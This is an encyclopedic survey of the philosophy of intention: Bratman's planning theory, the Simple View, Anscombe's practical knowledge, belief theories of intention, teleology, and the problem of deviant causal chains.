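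Tenenbaum, in *Minimalism about Intention*, accepts that there are requirements of rationality but denies that intentions for the future create any of their own. In his example, Anna decides to take a holiday in Paris. Before she chooses Paris, her judgement that she should have a holiday already requires her to make sure she gets one. After she buys a non-refundable ticket, the money she has spent gives her a reason to go. The intention itself could bind her only in the days between deciding and paying. But if she switches to an equally good destination during those days for no particular reason, it is hard to see what she has done wrong.

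Tenenbaum argues that if dropping the intention is acceptable, so is failing to take the means of carrying it out, because the result is the same. At most, Anna must either book a room or give up the plan. He agrees that intentions settle questions, but he thinks they can do so simply because they usually last until the time for action, without any rule that they must.

A harder case for Tenenbaum is a man who cannot rank being a professional footballer against being a stay-at-home father. He decides on football and spends $200 on a ball and net. The next day, for no reason, he decides to be a stay-at-home father instead, which requires a $200 instructional DVD. He seems foolish to have wasted the money. Tenenbaum replies that we think this because we imagine him doing it again and again until he is poor. Accepting every drink offered at a party would be disastrous, but that does not mean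 one should refuse each of them. Similarly, a single change of mind can be rational even if a habit of changing one's mind would be ruinous.

Tenenbaum's argument is persuasive about one person's choices between options that are equally good or impossible to rank. But most of Bratman's case concerns coordination, self-governance and human limitations, which Tenenbaum discusses only briefly. He suggests that coordination is one end among many, so it can give us reasons to stick to our plans but not a strict requirement. Tenenbaum examines in detail the norms on dropping intentions and taking means, whereas Bratman's best-known argument about intentional action relies on the norm of consistency.

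### The Simple View and the two targets

If intentions are plans, how do they relate to doing things intentionally? The most natural answer is that doing A intentionally requires intending to do A, which Bratman called "the Simple View". As *Contrastive Intentions* notes, this strikes many people as obvious. We seem to choose the things we do intentionally, and choosing to do something seems to involve forming an intention to do it.

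Bratman tested the Simple View by imagining himself playing video games. In the first game, he has to guide a missile into a target. The game is difficult and he doubts that he will succeed, but he uses his skill and hits the target in the way he was trying to. He hits it intentionally, so the Simple View implies that he intended to hit it, which is plausible.

He then adds a second game of the same kind and, being ambidextrous, plays one with each hand. He hits target 1 and misses target 2. Hitting target 1 was still intentional, so on the Simple View he intended to hit it. He was trying just as hard to hit target 2, with equal skill and equally little confidence, so he must have intended to hit it too. Intending to hit both is also acceptable, because he could have hit both.

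In the final version, Bratman knows that the two games are connected so that he cannot hit both targets. If both are about to be hit, the machines shut down. There is a reward for hitting either one, and he decides that the better chance of a reward outweighs the risk of a shutdown. He tries for both and hits target 1. The argument then runs as follows:

1. He hits target 1 intentionally.
2. If the Simple View is true, he intends to hit target 1.
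3. His attitude to target 2 is the same, so he also intends to hit target 2.
4. He knows that he cannot hit both, so these two intentions are not strongly consistent, and it would be irrational to have them.
5. But trying for both targets is a sensible strategy, and he need not be irrational in any way.

So he does not have both intentions. Since his attitudes to the two targets are the same, he has neither. He therefore hits target 1 intentionally without intending to hit it, and the Simple View is false.

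One might object that only intentions for the future have to be consistent. Bratman replied that the games could be part of the player's plan for the day, and that intentions must still be consistent when the time comes to act on them, just as beliefs about the present must be as consistent as beliefs about the future. One might also object that the reward justifies having inconsistent intentions. But the player only has to try to hit each target to improve his chances, and he can do that without intending to hit each.

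A different objection is that the player intentionally hits only "one of the two targets", which he can consistently intend to do. Bratman agreed that this would be the right description if the player had fired a single gun at two targets close together. But the player watches target 1, adjusts his aim to it, and stops because he sees that he has hit that target. It seems too weak to say that he intentionally hit one or the other.

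Bratman allowed several accounts of what the agent does intend, such as that he intends to try to hit each target, or to hit each if he can. He proposed more generally that someone who acts intentionally must intend something, but not necessarily what they do intentionally. He used the term "motivational potential" for the things a person could do intentionally in carrying out an intention. A skilled basketball player who intends to take a jump shot may intentionally stop on the left foot, especially if that foot has recently been injured, without separately intending to. Bratman also applied the idea to some foreseen side effects.

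He acknowledged that the term was a placeholder and did not explain why these things are intentional. In the video game case, he suggested that the player hits the target intentionally if the player wants to hit it, intends to try for that reason, and succeeds through skill in the way he was trying to.

### Keeping the Simple View

Hugh McCann replied in 1991 that Bratman had posited too many states that resemble intentions. In his 1987 book, Bratman accepted that the player aims at target 1 "with the intention" of hitting it, but he held that the phrase is ambiguous and here means only that a desire to hit the target guides the player's action, not that the player intends to hit it. McCann objected that this separates the intention with which someone acts from intending, when a theory of intention should bring them together. A defender of the Simple View can instead say that an intention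 is just a desire that guides action. On this view, the player intends to hit both targets, and the good reason to pursue both overrides the norm of consistency.

Núñez offers a way to keep a strict norm. Just as the traveller to Venice need not intend to wake at six, the player need not avoid intending two incompatible ends unless he believes that intending one would prevent the other. He does not believe this, because he may well miss. If target 1 were so easy that he was sure to hit it if he intended to, he would sabotage his own efforts by also intending to hit target 2. Núñez argues only that people who think the player intends to hit both targets can accept this norm, not that it should replace Bratman's.

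The revised norm fits the player better than it fits Anna. Suppose she doubts whether she will get to Daytona Beach or to Poughkeepsie, even if she intends to. She could then intend to spend the same week in both without violating the norm, but her friend would not know where to book a room. Bratman's stricter norm explains why such a plan is defective.

Other philosophers, including Holton, appeal to partial intentions, by analogy with partial beliefs. A person can consistently give each of two horses in a race a 40 per cent chance of winning, although only one can win. Similarly, the player might partly intend to hit each target. This preserves a version of the Simple View on which intentional action requires at least a partial intention. But a partial intention to go to Daytona Beach would be a poor basis for booking a hotel, so it would lack much of the planning role that led Bratman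 to treat intentions as a distinct state.

### Acting without a plan

On Bratman's proposal, someone who acts intentionally must still intend something. If intentions are plans, it is not obvious why. Actions that take time or require a choice of means need something to guide them, but a desire or a skill may be able to do that.

In a note to his 1984 paper, Bratman imagined that someone unexpectedly throws him a ball and he reaches up and catches it. The catch is intentional, unlike a blink as the ball approaches, but perhaps he did not intend to do anything. He left open whether a standing intention to protect himself from flying objects might account for the catch. If no such intention does, he wrote, his claim that intentional action involves an intention would hold only for the central cases.

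Bratman later allowed that there can be intentional action without intention. Setiya objects that this gives up the attempt to find what unites the uses of the word "intention". Anyone who does something for a reason does it intentionally, and Bratman's theory does not explain why acting for a reason should involve having a plan.

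## Intention as knowledge of what one is doing

People acting for a reason can usually say what they are doing and why, without stopping to check. Anscombe thought this knowledge was essential to acting intentionally, and some later philosophers have argued that an intention is itself a special kind of belief about what one is doing or going to do. This view would explain why acting for a reason always involves an intention, which Bratman's theory left unexplained.

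These philosophers disagree about whether intentions cause actions. Anscombe denied it. Michael Thompson thinks that intending is an early stage of acting, so on his view there is no separate state to cause the action. Gilbert Harman, David Velleman and Kieran Setiya hold that intending involves believing, and they treat intention as a mental state that can cause action. Teleologists such as George Wilson, Carl Ginet and Scott Sehon reject inner causes, as Anscombe did, but they explain actions by their goals rather than by the agent's knowledge.

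### The question "Why?"

*A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* (Speaks 2004) illustrates different uses of the question "Why?" If someone says that the cafeteria is serving french fries, the question may be a request for evidence, such as a sign. If the lights have gone out, it is a request for a cause, such as a blown fuse. If a man suddenly leaves a lecture, it is a request for his reason, such as wanting more coffee. Anscombe's definition of intentional action uses the question in this last sense. But she could not define that sense simply as a request for a reason for acting, because that would have been circular. She therefore described which answers count as accepting the question and which count as rejecting it.

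Someone who answers "Why are you doing that?" with "I did not know I was doing that" rejects the question. *Anscombe's Intention*, from God and the Good Life, quotes Anscombe's example of a man who knows that he is sawing a plank but not that his saw is squeaking. He can explain why he is sawing, but if someone asks why he is making that noise, he can only say that he hadn't noticed. So he is sawing intentionally but not making the noise intentionally. People also reject the question when a movement was involuntary, like the spasm that sometimes comes as they fall asleep.

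Anscombe's main example is a man moving his arm up and down at a pump. If we ask why he is doing this, the answer is that he is pumping water. If we keep asking "Why?", we learn that he is replenishing the water supply of a house, that the water is poisoned and he is poisoning the people who live there, and that he wants to kill them, which he thinks will help to bring about world peace. Most of these answers redescribe what the man is already doing, each more broadly than the one before. The last is about the future and gives the intention with which he does all the rest. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the question "Why?" also separates intentions from predictions. If it applies to "I am going to pump some water", the speaker is expressing an intention. Anscombe could therefore connect all three uses of the word "intention" without first describing a mental state.

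Suppose instead that the man knows about the poison but says, "I didn't care about that, I was only doing my job." Anscombe held that this answer falls outside the range that defines intentional action, so by her criterion he does not poison the household intentionally. Setiya thinks he does, although he agrees the man doesn't intend to. Many people would side with Setiya, perhaps because they blame the man for carrying on.

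### Knowing without observation

The man at the pump knows that he is pumping without having to watch his arm. Anscombe called this "knowledge without observation" and compared it to knowing the position of one's limbs. People usually know whether a knee is bent without relying on a separate sensation, such as a tingle, and she would have counted relying on one as observing the knee. She also meant to exclude conclusions drawn from evidence. She accepted that people often rely partly on their senses to know what they are doing, as when the man looks to see whether water is coming out, but she claimed that their knowledge goes beyond what observation alone could support.

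People can know about a sleep spasm without observation too, so this kind of knowledge cannot by itself distinguish intentional actions from other movements. Anscombe added that in the intentional cases, people also know without observation why they are moving. Speaks argues that the two conditions together still do not define intentional action. A dizzy person may know without observation both that they are falling and that dizziness is the cause, yet they do not fall intentionally. Conversely, people who deceive themselves may act intentionally without knowing their real reasons. Speaks also suspects that the definition gets the explanation backwards. The fact that someone is walking to the refrigerator intentionally seems to explain why they know without observation that they are walking there.

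These objections would be hard to answer if Anscombe had meant only that agents know what they are doing without looking. But she also held that an agent's knowledge is "the cause of what it understands", a phrase she took from Thomas Aquinas.

### What a formal cause is

Aquinas used the idea to explain how God knows the world. In his view, created things exist as a result of God's knowledge of them, whereas a person who knows that it is raining has taken in a fact that was there anyway. Anscombe thought that people's knowledge of their own actions has something in common with God's knowledge as Aquinas described it.

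Anscombe illustrated the difference with a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Suppose both lists include coffee but the man has bought tea. The detective has made a mistake about what happened and should correct the list. The shopper could not fix his mistake by crossing out "coffee", because he bought the wrong thing. Knowledge of what one is doing is like the shopper's list. She held that when this knowledge doesn't match what happens, and the agent was not misinformed, the mistake is in the performance.

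"Cause" in her phrase means what philosophers in the tradition of Aristotle call a formal cause, which is whatever makes some material the kind of thing it is. For example, the meaning of a sentence on a blackboard makes the chalk marks a sentence, but it does not move the chalk. An efficient cause, by contrast, produces an effect, as the blow of an axe makes a tree fall.

In *Understanding "Practical Knowledge"*, Schwenkler applies this to Vashti, who is moving her hand to crack an egg to make a soufflé for her daughter's breakfast. Someone could make the same movements while cooking an omelette for lunch. Vashti is making a soufflé because she understands cracking the egg as a step towards one. Without this understanding, her hand might still move and the egg might still break, but she would not be doing one thing as a means to another. This understanding, which Anscombe called practical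 knowledge, is therefore part of what makes her movements the action of making a soufflé.

In Thomas Hobbes's more familiar picture, thoughts are small motions inside the body that start the visible ones. Anscombe's picture does not require such motions, which leads to a difficulty she raised herself. She had seen notes of a lecture in which Wittgenstein imagined leaves that say "Now I'll go this way" as the wind blows them about. If Vashti's thoughts only organised movements that would have happened anyway, she would be no more in control than the leaves.

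Schwenkler answers with another idea from Aquinas, that knowledge is practical when it aims at producing something within the knower's power. Vashti uses her understanding of what she is making to guide her hand as she works. This is a good answer, but it seems to bring efficient causes back in, since her hand would move differently if she had something else in mind. The chapter *Practical Knowledge* argues that Anscombe meant the agent's knowledge to be both a formal and an efficient cause. In 1983, however, Anscombe denied that an action's relation to the intention it carries out is causal. One can therefore accept her account of what unifies an action without accepting her view that intentions are not causes.

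### Intending as being under way

Thompson's 2008 theory begins with the grammar of action. "She is crossing the road" can be true even if a car hits her as she steps off the kerb, so people can be doing something that they never finish. We can also say today that "he is visiting the zoo next Thursday", before he has done anything about it. Thompson concludes that to intend to do something is to be already in progress towards doing it intentionally, even if the progress is so slight that it would be odd to say the person is doing it.

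The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the view that dividing an activity into intending, preparing and doing is largely arbitrary with respect to the activity itself. Cooking makes this plausible. Someone who decides to make an omelette checks the fridge, leaves time to go to the shop, buys milk, melts butter and breaks the eggs.

Thompson's theory explains why people always intend to do something, while they believe that something is the case. "I intend to go home" is hard to restate with a "that" clause. "I intend that I will be going home" suggests that the speaker doesn't care about getting there. "I intend that I will have got home" would be satisfied if somebody carried the speaker there, and "I intend that I go home" sounds like a habit. If intending is being on the way to doing something, its object has to be something one can do.

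Thompson also argues from the way we explain actions. We can say that the cook is breaking eggs because he is making an omelette, or because he intends to make one. We can explain his intention to break eggs in the same two ways. If he is breaking eggs because he is making an omelette, it seems to follow that he is breaking them because he intends to make one. Thompson can easily explain this connection, since on his theory an intention and an action under way are the same kind of thing.

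Neither argument rules out that intentions are mental states. Setiya suggests that if an intention is a state that guides what it represents, it must represent something that can be guided, which would explain why people intend to do things. He also points out that we explain actions by beliefs, as when someone takes an umbrella because they think it will rain. Beliefs are mental states, so if intentions are too, it is easier to see what this explanation has in common with other explanations of action.

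A common objection is that preparing to do something is different from doing it. Someone who buys flour and eggs for a cake they will bake next week has not begun to bake, and the criminal law may treat preparation differently from an attempt. Thompson can reply that this person is under way towards baking without yet baking. But someone can intend to blink at three o'clock tomorrow without preparing to. If they too count as under way, it is hard to imagine a counterexample to the theory, but also hard to say how being under way differs from having a mental state of intending.

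Mistakes are a more serious problem. Suppose a man intends to walk home by the shortest route but has taken a wrong turn. If he is no longer under way towards doing so, Thompson's theory is false, because he still intends to. If he is under way, he is under way towards something that has become impossible. It is then hard to say what makes his steps part of walking home by the shortest route, except that he intends them to be.

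People can also have intentions that do not correspond to any one action. Someone may intend not to be hit by a car on the way home, to have either wine or dessert but not both, or to read a book tonight if there is nothing on the radio. It would be strained to say that this person is already on the way to performing a particular action. Thompson's theory at least needs an addition to cover such intentions, whereas if intentions are mental states, they can represent a choice or a condition as easily as beliefs can.

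### Intentions as beliefs

In *Practical Reasoning* (1976), Gilbert Harman argued that anyone who intends to do something believes they will do it. His example is Albert, who intends to be in Rome next summer but admits he might change his mind. Harman answers that Albert's intention and belief are qualified in the same way. If the admission means he does not flatly believe he will be in Rome, he does not flatly intend to be there either.

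A sniper who fires at a distant soldier with little hope of hitting him is a harder case. If the shot succeeds, he kills the soldier intentionally, but he did not believe he would. Harman replied that the sniper does not flatly intend to kill the soldier, because people can do something intentionally without intending it. We call the killing intentional partly because the sniper had a reason not to do it. If he hits a bull's-eye on a firing range with an equally lucky shot, we don't say he hit it intentionally.

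The link with belief helps to explain the norms that Bratman defended. If intending involves believing, intentions have to be consistent because beliefs do. Harman explained means-end reasoning similarly. Someone who expects to win at cards has a more coherent view of the future if they can also explain how they will win, and a plan to cheat would provide the explanation. Bratman has objected that another belief could provide the missing explanation. If Anna believes that she will go on holiday to Daytona Beach and that this requires a hotel, her beliefs will fit together once she believes that she will book one. It remains unclear why she must also intend to book it.

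Harman took intentions to be "a real part of the causal and explanatory order". He also thought that many intentions represent themselves as causes. When Judy decides to take a cab to a party, she expects to walk to the cabstand because she has decided to. On Harman's account, she intends that this very intention will lead her there. An intention to stay at home is different, since Judy would normally stay in without one. She forms it to settle the matter, so that she can think about other things.

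This raises the question of how intentions differ from self-fulfilling predictions. Harman credits Derek Parfit with the example of an insomniac who stays awake because he believes that he will. The insomniac may even realise that his belief is keeping him awake, but he does not intend to stay awake. Harman answered that someone who does intend to stay awake bases the conclusion that he will on a desire to do so. Velleman also appeals to desire. In the definition quoted by MIT OpenCourseWare, he describes an intention as a self-fulfilling expectation that is motivated by a desire for its fulfilment and that represents itself as both self-fulfilling and motivated in this way.

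Velleman first explained how such an expectation moves people to act by proposing that they have a general desire to know what they are doing. Once a woman expects to go to the shop, she can satisfy this desire by going. Bratman objected that the same desire should then give people a motive to fulfil their other expectations about themselves, such as tripping over a step or mispronouncing a word. The woman could also satisfy the desire by giving up the belief that she will go to the shop. Velleman later replaced the desire with an aim that works below the level of conscious motives, but this does not obviously solve the problem, because a general aim of fulfilling expectations would also apply to the expectation of tripping.

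Setiya takes an intention to be a belief about what one is doing, or is going to do, that can itself guide and motivate the action, so he does not rely on a general desire of this kind. When someone acts for a reason, the belief also includes the reason. This connects intention with acting for a reason more directly than Bratman's theory does. It also excludes the expectation that one will trip, because that expectation does not guide or motivate the tripping. But Setiya's definition includes the power to motivate, so it does not explain why only some beliefs have this power.

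In *Intending is Believing*, Marušić and Schwenkler distinguish intentions from other beliefs by what they are based on. A student who says "I am going to fail this exam" may believe it because she has not studied, or because she has decided to fail, perhaps to impress someone she likes. Marušić and Schwenkler say the second belief is an intention because it is based on practical reasoning. They think that when an outcome is up to her, her beliefs help to determine what she does.

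Some philosophers, including John McDowell and Sebastian Rödl, hold that when all goes well, an intention in action is knowledge of what one is doing. They treat an intention that fails as a defective case. One cannot know that one is crossing the road unless one is crossing it, so they conclude that this knowledge cannot be a separate cause of the crossing. Belief theorists avoid this conclusion because one can believe that one is crossing the road even if one is not.

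### The man making carbon copies

Davidson's best-known counterexample is a man who presses hard as he writes because he wants to make ten legible carbon copies, but doubts that the pressure is reaching the bottom sheet. Davidson held that if it is, the man is making ten copies intentionally, although he neither knows nor believes that he is. That would be a problem for Anscombe and for anyone who thinks that doing something intentionally requires believing that one is doing it.

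Thompson and others reply that whether the man knows he is making ten copies depends on whether he can try again. Normally he could check the copies and make more if only five came out. Then he knows that he is making ten, just as someone can know that they are crossing a road without knowing that they will reach the other side. If a contest allows him only one attempt, he may not know. But then his success may be too lucky to count as intentional, like the sniper's bull's-eye.

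This reply makes Davidson's example much less decisive, but it does not work for an example that Schwenkler published in 2019. A man is filling one of many cisterns to poison a household. He knows that several of the cisterns are broken but not which ones. The one he is filling happens to be sound, and he is in full control of what he is doing, so he is filling it intentionally. Yet the most he can say is that he thinks he is filling it. This is strong evidence that intentional action does not require knowledge, but it does not refute the belief theories, since the man may well believe that he is filling the cistern.

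An example from Setiya further challenges the view that doing something intentionally requires believing that one is doing it. Someone recovering from paralysis does not know whether they can clench their fist yet. They try behind their back while the hand is numb, and the fist closes. They seem to have clenched it intentionally without believing that they were doing so. One can reply, as Harman does in later work, that they intended only to try. But then they would have done everything they intended even if the hand had stayed limp, which seems wrong. Setiya himself replies that belief comes in degrees, and that forming an intention makes people more confident than they would otherwise be.

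Setiya also proposed that anyone who acts intentionally must do something in the belief that they are doing it. The man with the carbon paper believes he is writing, and the patient believes they are trying to close a hand. Davidson accepted a similar condition. Speaks finds this weaker claim plausible but points out that it can no longer be used to tell which actions are intentional. Someone who alerts a burglar by flicking a switch meets the condition because they believe they are flicking the switch, but they do not alert the burglar intentionally.

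### Licensed wishful thinking

Grice agreed that intending requires believing that one will succeed, but he denied that the intention can be that belief. We usually need evidence before we form a belief. A person who decides to go to a concert may have had no evidence beforehand that they would go, and they decide to go because they want to. Grice complained that if the decision consists in coming to believe that they will go, it is "a case of licensed wishful thinking".

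He proposed that people infer what they will do from what they know about their own will and abilities. Sarah Paul has developed this idea, arguing that the inference happens so quickly and automatically that people do not notice it. An intention can still cause an action on this account, because the belief about what one will do comes from knowing that one has the intention. Critics reply that people would then know their own actions as they might know a stranger's.

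Harman and Velleman answer Grice by pointing out that deciding to do something gives a person evidence that they will do it. Once the person has decided to go to the concert, they know that they have decided and that they generally do what they decide to do. They lacked this evidence beforehand, but they have it as soon as they form the belief. But the same reasoning seems to permit too much. Suppose that someone has no evidence that they can jump across a wide chasm but knows that they would succeed if they believed they could. By Harman and Velleman's standard, they may form the belief. Rae Langton and others object that this makes an intention look like an act of faith.

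Setiya suggests that people may form such beliefs without prior evidence if they know how to do the thing. This explains why deciding to walk to the shop differs from trusting oneself to clear the chasm. When a person knows how to walk, it is no accident that the belief comes true.

Marušić and Schwenkler question whether evidence should settle the matter at all. A belief needs evidence when it has to reflect facts that do not depend on it. But if it is up to Jack whether he sees a film, there is no independent fact about his going for evidence to reveal. He still has to find out whether the film is showing and whether he can get there in time, because these facts affect whether going is worthwhile. If he learns that getting there will be difficult, he can set off earlier, whereas someone predicting his behaviour might have to become less confident that he will go.

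This is a good answer for actions that people can perform whenever they choose. It is less convincing for someone who intends to post some bills on the way to work but knows that they are forgetful. Remembering is not simply up to them, and their record of forgetting is evidence that they may not remember this time. They would be unwise to believe that they will post the bills just because posting them is worthwhile, yet they can still intend to.

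### Explaining actions by their goals

Teleologists explain an action by saying what it is for. If a woman goes to the kitchen to get a drink, getting a drink explains why she went. Teleologists deny that this explanation really refers to a state inside her that caused her legs to move. Wilson and Ginet treat the intention with which someone acts as basic and try to explain intentional action in terms of it.

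Some actions have no further goal, so Wilson and Ginet allow the goal to be the action itself. A man raises his arm intentionally if he intends, of the movement he is making, that it be or promote his raising his arm. Alfred Mele objected that the man might have this intention without its making any difference to the movement, in which case he would not be raising his arm intentionally. Mele concluded that the intention must also cause the movement. Setiya thinks this misunderstands the teleologists, who mean that the movement is directed at a goal, not that a mental state accompanies it. They deny that this directedness consists in a mental state's causing the movement.

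Non-causalists still have to meet Davidson's challenge to explain what makes one of several good reasons the reason for which someone acted. Guido Löhrer and Sehon answer by asking what the person would have done in different circumstances. Suppose Mary eats some asparagus, which is healthy and delicious. If she would have eaten it even if it had not been delicious, but would not have eaten it if it had been unhealthy, she ate it for her health. Löhrer and Sehon hold that what she would have done depends on the goal of her action, not on which of her mental states caused it.

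A causalist can ask why these things are true of Mary. The obvious explanation is that her concern for her health moved her to eat and her liking for the taste did not. The test can also give the wrong result. Suppose Mary eats the asparagus for her health, but if it had been unhealthy, she would have noticed how good it smelled and eaten it for the taste. She would have eaten it either way, so the test fails to identify health as her reason. A causalist can say that her desire for health caused her to eat, and that her desire for the taste would have done so if the asparagus had been unhealthy. A teleologist could treat the test as only evidence of her goal and insist that nothing deeper explains why health was the goal, but Davidson was asking for such an explanation.

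Setiya raises a further problem for teleologists who treat the goal of an action as basic. If Mary is eating asparagus in order to be healthy, she must want to be healthy and believe that eating it will help. This makes sense if her intention is a kind of desire that works together with her beliefs about means, but these teleologists need another explanation of why she could not have the goal without the desire and the belief.

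## When an intention causes the movement in the wrong way

Davidson's answer to his own challenge was that Mary eats the asparagus for whichever reason causes her to eat it. That makes a cause necessary for acting for a reason, but it may not be sufficient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a general formula for causal theories that makes both claims:

An event B is an intentional action if and only if mental states S1, …, Sn cause B.

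Here B is a bodily movement, and the mental states are those that make it reasonable from the agent's point of view.

Davidson gave a counterexample in 1973. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would do it. This desire and belief so unnerve him that his grip loosens. They would make letting go reasonable from his point of view, and they cause his hand to open, but he never chose to let go and did not do it intentionally.

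Adding an intention to the chain does not help. Keil points out in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?* that the climber might form the intention to let go at once, and that this intention might then unnerve him. Causal theorists add "in the right way" to exclude such deviant causal chains, but it is hard to say what the right way is without saying that the agent acts.

### The climber and the nephew

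Roderick Chisholm described a different case in 1966. A man intends to kill his uncle to inherit a fortune. On the way to his uncle's house, he accidentally runs over and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. His intention caused the journey and the journey caused the death he wanted, but he did not kill his uncle intentionally.

The nephew intentionally performed several basic actions, such as steering the car. A basic action is one that a person can do without doing something else first. The causal chain went wrong between these actions and their result, and philosophers call this consequential or secondary deviance. In the climber's case, the chain went wrong between his mental states and the movement of his hand, so he did not perform even a basic action. This is called basic or primary deviance.

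The distinction does not depend on whether the chain goes wrong inside the body. Ralf Stoecker imagined a man who injects himself with a useless drug to cure his nausea. He is so clumsy with the needle that the pain makes him vomit, which cures him. The chain goes wrong inside his body, but only after he has intentionally given himself the injection, so this case belongs with the nephew's.

The standard conception can account for these examples. The nephew's killing of his uncle is an unintentional action, because it derives from his intentional driving. The climber's loosening of his grip is not an action, because it is not intentional under any description. The examples are a problem only for the causal theory, because the formula implies that both the killing and the loosening are intentional.

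### Matching the agent's plan

A natural way to handle the nephew's case is to require that events follow the agent's plan. The nephew planned to kill his uncle at the house, but he ran him over by accident on the way there. Alfred Mele and Paul Moser included a condition of this kind in their 1994 analysis of intentional action.

It is hard to say how closely events must match the plan. Davidson borrowed an example from Daniel Bennett in which a gunman's shot misses but sets off a stampede of wild pigs, which kills the man he was aiming at. Keil observes that the gunman had not considered pigs, so the stampede contradicts no particular part of his plan. He compares plans to novels. If Flaubert does not tell us whether Emma Bovary has a mole on her right shoulder, there is no fact of the matter. Plans have similar gaps, and events can fill them in countless ways, only some of which are deviant.

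Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, argues that adding detail to the plan will not solve the problem. Suppose the gunman plans for the bullet to hit the victim in the chest. It does, but the victim is wearing a bulletproof vest and dies because the impact knocks them onto a knife. We could add to the plan that the bullet itself must kill the victim, but someone could then invent another case, and the plan would soon be more detailed than any real person's.

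Even a perfect match with the plan may not be enough. In another of Di Nucci's examples, Ian's bullet kills Jen exactly as he planned, but only because an invisible superhero takes control of it halfway and guides it to her. Mele and Moser's analysis might exclude this case, but only because it also requires the agent to have reliable control over whether he succeeds.

Requiring events to match the agent's plan helps even less in the climber's case. Loosening his grip would be a basic action, so his plan need not include steps for doing it. If he plans to get rid of the other man by loosening his grip, what happens matches the plan. We could add to the plan that his nerves must not cause the loosening, but people do not normally plan how their intentions will move their fingers.

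### Repairs for the climber's case

One repair is to require that nothing come between the intention and the movement, as nervousness does in the climber's case. In 1992 Mele appealed to the idea that an intention must be the proximate cause of an action. Myles Brand had earlier insisted that there be no causal gap between the mental state and the start of the bodily process that leads to the movement. This excludes the climber's case, but it is unclear what counts as a gap. John Bishop objected that the idea of a proximate cause makes no more sense than that of neighbouring points on a line, since there is always another point between any two. We also need to know why nervousness may not come between an intention and a movement if nerve signals may.

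Mele discussed a variation in 2003 that shows why proximity is not enough. The climber's intention sends signals to his muscles and his fingers start to move. Feeling them move unnerves him, and his grip gives way. The intention started the movement in the normal way, but Mele denies that the climber performs the action of dropping his partner, because the climber is no longer guiding his hand.

Christopher Peacocke, Bishop and Michael Smith appeal to what would have happened in different circumstances. If the rope had been stickier, a climber who was letting go intentionally would have moved his hand differently. If he had realised that a safety latch was holding the rope to his hips, he would have dealt with it too. The unnerved climber would not have made these adjustments. This test gives the right result and explains it better than proximity does, because it allows any number of intervening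 events as long as the movement stays sensitive to what the agent is trying to do.

Keil objects that such a test goes beyond Davidson's theory, which is only about which events cause others. That is a reason not to credit Davidson with the repair, rather than a reason to reject it. A harder problem is deciding whose sensitivity counts. Suppose a hidden helper reads the climber's intention and moves the climber's fingers for him, making whatever adjustments the rope requires. The movement would pass the test, but it is doubtful that the climber would be making it.

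In 1978 Harry Frankfurt argued that we should look at whether the person is guiding the movement while it happens, not at what precedes it. Guidance does not require constant intervention. A driver coasting downhill may be satisfied with the car's speed and direction and never adjust them, but is still guiding the car if ready and able to intervene effectively. The unnerved climber has lost this ability. If he could have tightened his grip at any moment but was content to let the rope slip, Frankfurt's account would suggest that he was letting his partner fall, which seems right.

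Frankfurt also distinguished movements that a person guides from those guided by a mechanism that we cannot identify with the person, such as the one that adjusts our pupils to the light. This distinction would exclude the hidden helper. But to apply it, we must already know when a mechanism's activity counts as the person's own, which is much of what a theory of action was supposed to explain.

Di Nucci argues from the need for guidance that causal theories are false, since whether someone is in control does not depend only on what caused the movement. Setiya instead makes guidance part of a causal theory. On his account, when someone performs a basic action intentionally, a desire both causes the behaviour and continues to guide it towards what the person wants. Di Nucci's argument works against theories that include only what started a movement, but Setiya's theory also includes what sustains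 it. Setiya's condition handles the climber but not the gunman, who cannot guide the bullet once he has fired. Someone who adopts the condition would still need to appeal to something like the agent's plan to account for an action's consequences.

Other philosophers try to explain guidance by looking at how the mind controls movement. In *Experts and Deviants*, Wu argues that theories of action have left out attention, which he considers central to control. On this approach, letting go intentionally would involve attending to the rope and the hand in a way that directs the movement, and nervousness bypasses that process. Myrto Mylopoulos and Elisabeth Pacherie locate the failure in motor intentions, which represent a movement in finer detail than an intention to let go now or at the next ledge. Joshua Shepherd locates it in the causal pathways that make flexible behaviour possible.

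These proposals help clarify guidance, but deviance can recur between the intention and the motor representation. The climber's nervousness might trigger the motor representation for opening his hand, and that representation would then control the movement normally. We would still have to say how an intention must produce a motor representation for the movement to count as an action. *Is motor representation a potential answer to the problem of causal deviance?* (2025) critically examines four theories that use such representations to solve the problem.

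Alvin Goldman thought that philosophers could leave the details to neurophysiology. Keil replies that scientists cannot look for what deviant chains have in common until someone has decided which chains are deviant. He compares deviance to the side effects of a medicine, which differ from its main effect only in being unwanted. His argument seems too pessimistic about the climber, since losing control of one's hand may well have a distinctive physical cause. It is more convincing about the nephew, whose brain and muscles worked perfectly.

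*An attempt at a general solution* (2024) starts with an account of skilful performance and extends it to intentional action, perception and knowledge, where a belief can be justified but true only by luck. This approach fits the climber's case well, since his grip loosens without any exercise of skill. Yashin (2025), in *Causal Deviance in Brain–Computer Interfaces (BCIs)*, considers devices that convert brain activity into commands for a machine. An intention might cause such a device to respond without the person controlling it, and Yashin stresses that the difference between having and lacking control can be subtle. Kelley (2026), in *The Normative Function of Intentional Action*, offers an explanation of why an action must reach some threshold of control to be intentional. In Kelley's view, the concept of intentional action serves to direct our evaluations to what matters most. If so,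 we may not be able to find the threshold just by studying how the body works.

### Davidson's doubt

Davidson wrote that he despaired of spelling out how attitudes must cause an action if they are to rationalise it. He had considered a law proposed by Paul Churchland. Under this law, a person performs an action if they want some result, believe the action is the best way to bring it about, have no overriding want, and both know how and are able to perform the action. Davidson objected that someone might meet all these conditions and still not act, because they never put the desire and the belief together.

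Davidson thought that a complete list of the conditions for acting intentionally would make the words "in the right way" unnecessary. It would give us a law that whenever the conditions hold, the person acts intentionally, and the law would not even have to mention causes. But he also argued that no strict laws connect mental states, described as mental, with physical movements, so he concluded that no one could complete the list. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he suggested that the causal theory is best understood as giving only necessary conditions for agency.

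Keil defends this conclusion, but the argument does not exclude every repair. We can explain the difference between steering a car and skidding without a law that predicts when drivers will steer. Similarly, an account of guidance could describe what happens when people act, without specifying conditions under which they always act. No such account has won general agreement. Rival theories that give up causes may not avoid the difficulty either, since Sarah Paul and others have argued that they face problems parallel to deviance.

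### Whether the chain leaves out the agent

Some philosophers, such as E. J. Lowe, think deviance is a symptom of a deeper problem. They argue that if all that happens is events causing other events, nobody does anything. This is known as the problem of the disappearing agent.

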